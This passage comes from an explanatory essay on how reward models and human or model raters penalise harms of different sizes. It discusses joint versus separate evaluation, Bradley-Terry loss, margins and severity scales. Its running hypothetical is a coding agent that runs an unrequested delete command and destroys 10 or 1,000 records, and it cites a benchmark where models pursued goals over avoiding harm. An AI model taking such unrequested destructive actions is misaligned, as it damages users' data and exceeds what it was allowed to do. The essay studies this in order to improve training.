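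The total is 840 prompts per model. The cost should be modest unless the transcripts are very long. Marks and Vollberg spent about $70 on all their data collection, although their prompts were much shorter.

Every prompt except those that include history should start a fresh context, with no stored memory of earlier prompts. Scores and choices also need separate prompts, because a model that has just scored two transcripts 3 and 2 will probably choose the one it scored 2 as worse. The experimenter can calculate joint penalties by subtracting the joint scores from the average baseline in the separate condition, so that joint and separate penalties have the same starting point.

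The instructions should be the developer's ordinary ones, without phrases that reveal a test or imply that the agent performed badly. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), false hints of failure misled judge models more often than false hints of success on four of five sets of tasks. Yagubyan found that switching to a prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases he tested, so the whole design is worth repeating with a second wording.

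For joint prompts, the experimenter should report the results for each transcript order separately before combining them. If a model always picks the first transcript as worse, each transcript will be picked half the time across both orders, and the model will look indifferent to the number of records. The title of *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes this problem. A sensible rule is to count a preference only if the model usually picks the same transcript in both orders.

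The "equally bad" option is needed but not enough, because judge models seldom declare a tie. The control pair shows how often a model picks one transcript as worse when nothing important differs. If it consistently picks one table name as worse, its consistent choice of the 1,000-record transcript is weaker evidence that it is responding to harm. The control also helps interpret scores, since a half-point gap between 10 and 1,000 records means little if changing the table name produces the same gap.

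Yagubyan needed an average of 11 repeats for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50, and 15 for the least stable questions. Thirty repeats in each order are therefore enough to find the usual winner in most cases, but they give a rougher estimate of how often it wins. If the true rate is near 50%, the standard error over all 60 repeats is about 6 percentage points.

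Each repeat also has to generate a new answer. When Anand first tried to repeat his prompts, 99.8% of the repeats returned a stored copy of the earlier answer because the service he used saved responses, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. He found this by recording the identifier attached to each response. Some judges also returned empty answers when the limit on response length was too low, so the experimenter should count missing scores for each condition.

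More repeats make the result for one model more precise, but they don't add independent raters, so thirty runs of GPT-5 nano are evidence only about GPT-5 nano. To draw a wider conclusion, the experimenter needs several judge models, preferably from different developers. In a test with five openly available models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale.

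Model judges also cannot replace people if the aim is to learn how people penalise harm. Most of Marks and Vollberg's models rated isolated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in the original version of the task had rated the two about equally. A sample of human raters should therefore judge the same transcripts. If people and models respond differently to the number of records, a developer who replaces human raters with a model will also change how heavily training penalises large losses.

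## Which mode resembles the preference data used in training

Choosing between the 10-record and 1,000-record transcripts resembles joint evaluation, because the rater sees both. But developers' preference data seldom include such a pair. In the more usual kind of pair, the rater still sees two responses but may know as little about the size of the harm as someone who sees a single transcript.

### What the rater can compare

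A preference dataset usually consists of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A model writes the two responses independently, so they tend to differ in several ways at once, such as accuracy, length and tone. For example, a coding agent that attempts the same repair twice might run an unrequested delete command in only one attempt. It is much less likely to run the command in both attempts and delete 10 records in one and 1,000 in the other.

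A harmful output will therefore usually appear beside a harmless one. Suppose one rater compares the harmless baseline with the version that loses 10 records, and another compares the same baseline with the version that loses 1,000. Each rater sees two outputs but only one number of lost records, so this is separate evaluation of harm size.

Raters also judge each pair separately. Nobody asks them whether deleting records in one task is worse than giving dangerous medical advice in another, so nothing corrects the habit of judging a case only against others of its kind. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. If both deletions appear in the data, they will probably be in different tasks.

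Once trained, the reward model scores one output at a time, but it doesn't necessarily have the difficulty with numbers that people have when they rate outputs separately. If its training data included many choices between small and large losses, it could learn to give lower scores to larger losses, even when it scores a transcript alone.

### From choices to scores

Developers most often turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score, r, and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

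P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss for each pair:

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 point, and 0.05 when it leads by 3.

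Unanimous choices show which output is better but not by how much. If everyone prefers losing 10 records to losing 11, and everyone prefers losing 10 to losing 1,000, the two sets of labels are identical. In both cases, the training loss keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap between the two outputs' scores, so no finite gap is best. The final gap depends on when training stops, any limits the developer puts on extreme scores, and what the model has learned from other pairs.

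When raters disagree, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 75% prefer one output, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If 95% prefer it, the odds are 19 to 1 and the gap is about 2.94.

These gaps measure how much raters agree, not how severe the flaw is. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one. In the lucky-harm design, where the agent could not have known how many records it would delete, perhaps only 75% prefer the 10-record version, because many think luck is irrelevant and choose at random. The reward model would then learn a gap for the spelling mistake 2.7 times as large as the gap for the 990 extra deleted records.

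Agreement among raters can be a reasonable measure of how strong a preference is when the difference is subtle, such as which of two essays is better argued, because raters make more mistakes when the essays are close. It fails when a difference is trivial but obvious. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of an obvious spelling error and dangerously wrong medical advice, each of which nearly 100% of people would want corrected. They add that real datasets usually compare any two responses only once, so a developer can't observe the percentage of people who prefer one of them. The reward model has to infer it from similar pairs.

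Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can always find the best model from choices alone. In a version of their proof that uses the running example, two agents are identical except that agent A avoids destroying 1,000 records in one task and agent B avoids a spelling mistake in another. One developer cares more about the records and another more about spelling, but both prefer the undamaged database in the first task and the correct spelling in the second. Their labels are the same, so any method that uses only the labels must select the same agent for both developers, and that agent will be the wrong one for one of them.

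### How one extra comparison changes the penalties

In another invented example, 100 raters make each of three comparisons. 97 choose the baseline over the 10-record version, 98 choose the baseline over the 1,000-record version, and 95 choose the 10-record version over the 1,000-record version. The table shows the penalties that best fit these choices under the Bradley-Terry model, with and without the third comparison.

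| Comparisons in the data | Penalty, 10 records | Penalty, 1,000 records | Ratio | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against each harmful version | 3.48 | 3.89 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus the harmful versions against each other | 3.02 | 5.66 | 1.87 | 0.14 |

With only the first two comparisons, the penalties are almost equal because nearly everyone rejects both deletions, but the third comparison separates them. In the earlier choice between two risky repairs, training favoured the safer repair only if the ratio of the penalties was above 1.5, so the extra comparison would change what the agent learns to do. However, the larger penalty still comes from agreement among people, so the penalties would have been the same if people had made the same choices about a loss of 11 records instead of 1,000.

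The Bradley-Terry model also doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. Two outputs that each score −2 in different tasks may therefore not be equally bad. Penalties within a task avoid this problem because subtracting the harmful output's score from the baseline's cancels the added constant.

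Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the system itself on preferred and rejected responses. As Khorasani and colleagues point out, the standard DPO loss uses the direction of each preference but not its strength, so DPO has the same limits.

### Trading harm against usefulness

A choice between two outputs can contain information about the size of a harm if the more harmful output also has an advantage. Suppose agent A fixes the fault but deletes records, while agent B deletes nothing but fails to fix the fault. If raters prefer A when it deletes 10 records and B when it deletes 1,000, the reward model must score B between the two versions of A. This implies that raters value a working repair more than 10 records and less than 1,000. Comparisons using repairs of greater or lesser value would narrow the range further.

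Each rater still sees only one count, so this works only if people can tell that 1,000 records are worth more than the repair. The yardstick also applies only to the task in which raters made the choice.

*ManagerBench* (2025) puts AI models in conflicts of this kind, between achieving an operational goal and avoiding harm. The models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people had rated as more harmful, but many performed poorly even in those. The benchmark tests models' decisions and does not collect training labels, but a developer could ask raters to judge the same kind of conflict.

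### Recording how strong a preference is

A simpler approach is to ask raters how much better the preferred response is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants saw two responses side by side and could rate either one "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. Some judged the same pairs again in a later session. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first said "much better" and in 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The difference could be due to chance, since only 75 comparisons were repeated, but the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test models.

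If the highest rating on a preference scale is "much better", raters will probably give the baseline that rating whether they compare it with the version that deletes 10 records or the one that deletes 1,000. Their ratings would then not reflect the difference in harm between the two deletions.

Whitfill and Slocum avoid that ceiling by asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five people answered for more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing. The researchers then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, using DPO. On held-out pairs, the two models identified the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each pair by what people would pay, the model trained on amounts did better (56.7% to 52.8%). It did worse on matters of style (55.6%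 to 66.7%). This is what one would expect if the amounts directed training towards the differences people considered important.

Money may be less suitable for measuring harm. Whitfill and Slocum describe willingness to pay as a well-established measure, but the surveys about oil spills and renewable energy show that the amounts people offer can depend only weakly on how much they are buying. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum suggest, corrects for people who use larger sums in general, but it doesn't help people who have no idea what 1,000 records are worth.

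Developers can also infer how strong a preference is without asking. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response time, since people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are generally faster than others, so the method compares times only within similar groups, such as one person's choices. It then trains the reward model to score the two options further apart when the choice was faster. In tests with artificial data and simulated response times, it matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry method with 61–83% as much data. But people may reject both deletions almost instantly, and response times would then not distinguish them.

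*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. A rater could see the baseline beside the 10-record version as one pair, and the baseline beside the 1,000-record version as another. This would restore the comparison between harm sizes that ordinary labels lack, and it could also work across tasks. The question needs careful wording. The study's instructions to a model judge define a stronger preference as one where the chosen response is "clearly better", but correcting a spelling mistake can make a response clearly better without mattering much.

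### Using strength in training

Recording strength has no effect unless the training method uses it. One way is to add a margin, m, to the loss:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(r chosen − r rejected − m)))]

If the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss without a margin is only 0.05, so training does little to widen the gap. With a margin of 3, the loss is 0.69, the same as for two equal scores without a margin. Pairs with larger margins therefore tend to have larger gaps after training, although the loss doesn't require the gap to equal the margin.

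Khorasani and colleagues use margins with HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets that label how strong each preference is. By default, they set the margins to 1 for the weakest preference, 2 for the next and so on. This equal spacing is a convenience, and nothing shows that raters think of the labels as equally spaced. In a comparison on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, a reward model used as judge favoured their full method over standard DPO about 65% of the time. The full method also adjusted for response length and for differences between prompts, so the result can't be attributed to margins alone.

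### Rating severity separately

A developer can also collect a severity rating for each output and use the difference between two ratings as the margin, or subtract the severity from the reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model judge sees one response at a time and rates the harm that response delivers from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 3 includes "harm to identifiable people" and level 4 includes "large-scale harm". Destroying 10 customers' records might be a 3, but destroying 1,000 could be a 3 or a 4, depending on what the judge considers large.

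Broader levels hide more of the difference in harm between outputs. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) labels harm from 0 to 3, and its level for moderate harm includes noticeable damage, an individual's death, and everything in between. Both deletions would easily fit within one level. Raters usually assign such labels one output at a time, so evaluability is a problem here too, although the descriptions of the levels give raters something to compare the output with.

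Even a good severity rating may have little influence on training. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) have a model score the harmfulness of several responses to the same prompt, then train on pairs whose scores differ by more than a threshold. They also use the scores to divide the loss between a response's reasoning and its final answer. These two weights always add up to 1, so a pair with a very large difference in harm gets no more total weight than a pair just above the threshold.

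*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, uses severity more directly. A panel of experts labelled possible errors as mild, moderate or severe, and the scoring weights errors by severity. The labels also cover harm from leaving out something important, which a rater could easily miss in a response that looks harmless. The study uses these weights to assess models, but a developer could use a similar scheme in training.

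Ratings and comparisons can also complement each other. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The experts agreed more when comparing than when rating, scoring 0.795 against 0.697 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. But comparisons alone gave scores in arbitrary units, so the researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix points on the scale, then placed the others by comparison. A few incidents of known size could fix the points for harmful outputs in the same way, if raters agreed on their severity.

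### Early evidence that the modes disagree

The rates of disagreement between ratings and direct choices given earlier (58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo) come from the introduction to the study by Bansal and colleagues. The table below follows the study's detailed results, which reverse the two figures. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Result for each pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
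|---|---|---|
| Ratings and direct choice agreed | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but one response preferred directly | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but "equal" in the direct choice | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one mode and a preference in the other. Among pairs where people expressed a preference in both modes, about a third had opposite preferences (14.2 out of 41.5 percentage points). For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was about 38%. Chance would give 50%, so agreement was modest even without ties.

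But leaving out ties would discard the cases most relevant to harm size. Someone who rates both deletions a 2 and then says the larger one is worse falls into the second row. In that row, the side-by-side choice shows a difference that the ratings don't, possibly because evaluability was low or the scale was too coarse.

Some of the disagreement also comes from differences between people rather than from the mode. Different people gave the ratings and the choices, and people disagree even when they answer the same question. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's direct choices with the majority view of three others, agreement was only 62.7%, with half credit when just one side called the responses equal.

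Bansal and colleagues report the comparison most similar to joint versus separate evaluation in an appendix. Annotators saw two responses together and rated each from 1 to 7, the same scale used for single responses. Preferences based on these paired ratings disagreed with those based on single ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Since both sets of preferences came from ratings, a switch from ratings to choices can't explain the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but people who rated them singly marked the dense one down for its density. The appendix doesn't report how many of the disagreements were ties.

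The evaluation mode also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, and had each select the best of 64 responses to new instructions. They then measured how often the selected responses beat those of an older model, DaVinci-003. When people compared the responses directly, the win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When people rated responses singly, the model trained on ratings improved the win rate by about 5 points and the one trained on choices by about 4. That 1-point difference is too small to mean much, so training on choices had a clear advantage only when people compared responses directly.

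### Newer evidence

More recent studies find similar conflicts in model judges. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the term "score-comparison inconsistency" for this problem, in which a response with a lower single score can win a direct comparison. As described earlier, Tripathi and colleagues and Landesberg found that single scores tie far more often than direct comparisons. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) used direct comparisons because single scores barely registered the slight changes it measured in how much a response emphasised particular values.

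The two modes can agree much better when researchers combine many judgments. In one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Bradley-Terry scores calculated from people's pairwise choices. This doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues, who studied single pairs of responses from the same model to the same instruction and found that ratings and choices conflicted most when the responses were close in quality. Combining judgments averages out individual mistakes, and items that are far apart and easy to rank also raise the correlation across a whole dataset.

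The correlation also compares only rankings, so it wouldn't reveal flat penalties. If one method gave the 10-record and 1,000-record deletions penalties of 3.9 and 4.1, and another gave them 1 and 5, both would rank the deletions the same way.

### Matching the test to the data

The right mode therefore depends on which data the developer collects and what the raters see.

| Data used in training | Matching form of the test |
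|---|---|
| Choices between outputs that differ in harm size | Joint evaluation, with the developer's own choice question |
| Choices between a harmful and a harmless output | Separate groups, each comparing one harmful version with the baseline |
| Ratings of single outputs | Separate evaluation, on the developer's own scale |
| Ratings of several outputs shown together | Joint evaluation, with a score for each output |

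The second row matters most for ordinary preference data. An experimenter who ran only the usual joint condition would learn what raters think when they see both counts, and might wrongly assume that the labels contain the same information. The developer can find out which row applies by sampling pairs from the training data and counting how many contain two harms of the same kind but different sizes.

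Using the same evaluation mode as the preference data predicts what raters will put into that data, but to find out what a reward model learned from it, the experimenter has to examine the model's scores. The experimenter gives the model the baseline and the deletions of 10, 100 and 1,000 records one at a time, with the same prompt, and calculates penalties and exponents as for a human rater. The reward model's units don't affect the exponent, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves it unchanged. The control transcript with a different table name is useful too. For a system trained with DPO, the experimenter can use its implicit reward, which measures how much more or less probable training has made a response.

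Developers commonly check a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better output higher. That check isn't enough here, because a reward model with penalties of 3.9 and 4.1 for the two deletions would have perfect ranking accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises ranking accuracy for treating every mistaken ranking as equally harmful, and cites research in which it was often a poor predictor of a language model's performance after training.

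Kaufmann and colleagues instead propose measuring how well a reward model captures the distance in value between outputs. Their measure takes many pairs of outputs and calculates the correlation between the true gaps in value and the gaps in the reward model's scores, ignoring which output is better. A result of 0 means the reward model has learned nothing about distance, and 1 is ideal. Nobody knows the true gaps for deleted records, but the experimenter could estimate them by asking people how many small losses would be as bad as a large one.

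The reward model can be less or more sensitive to the size of a harm than the raters are. If joint raters penalise the larger loss much more heavily but the reward model penalises both losses about equally, the training data may contain too few pairs that differ in harm size. Adding such pairs, with a record of how much worse the larger loss is, might fix that, but collecting more labels of the usual kind wouldn't. If the reward model's penalties rise with the count even though the raters' don't, it may be using something its underlying language model already learned about data losses, and new training data could unintentionally change that.
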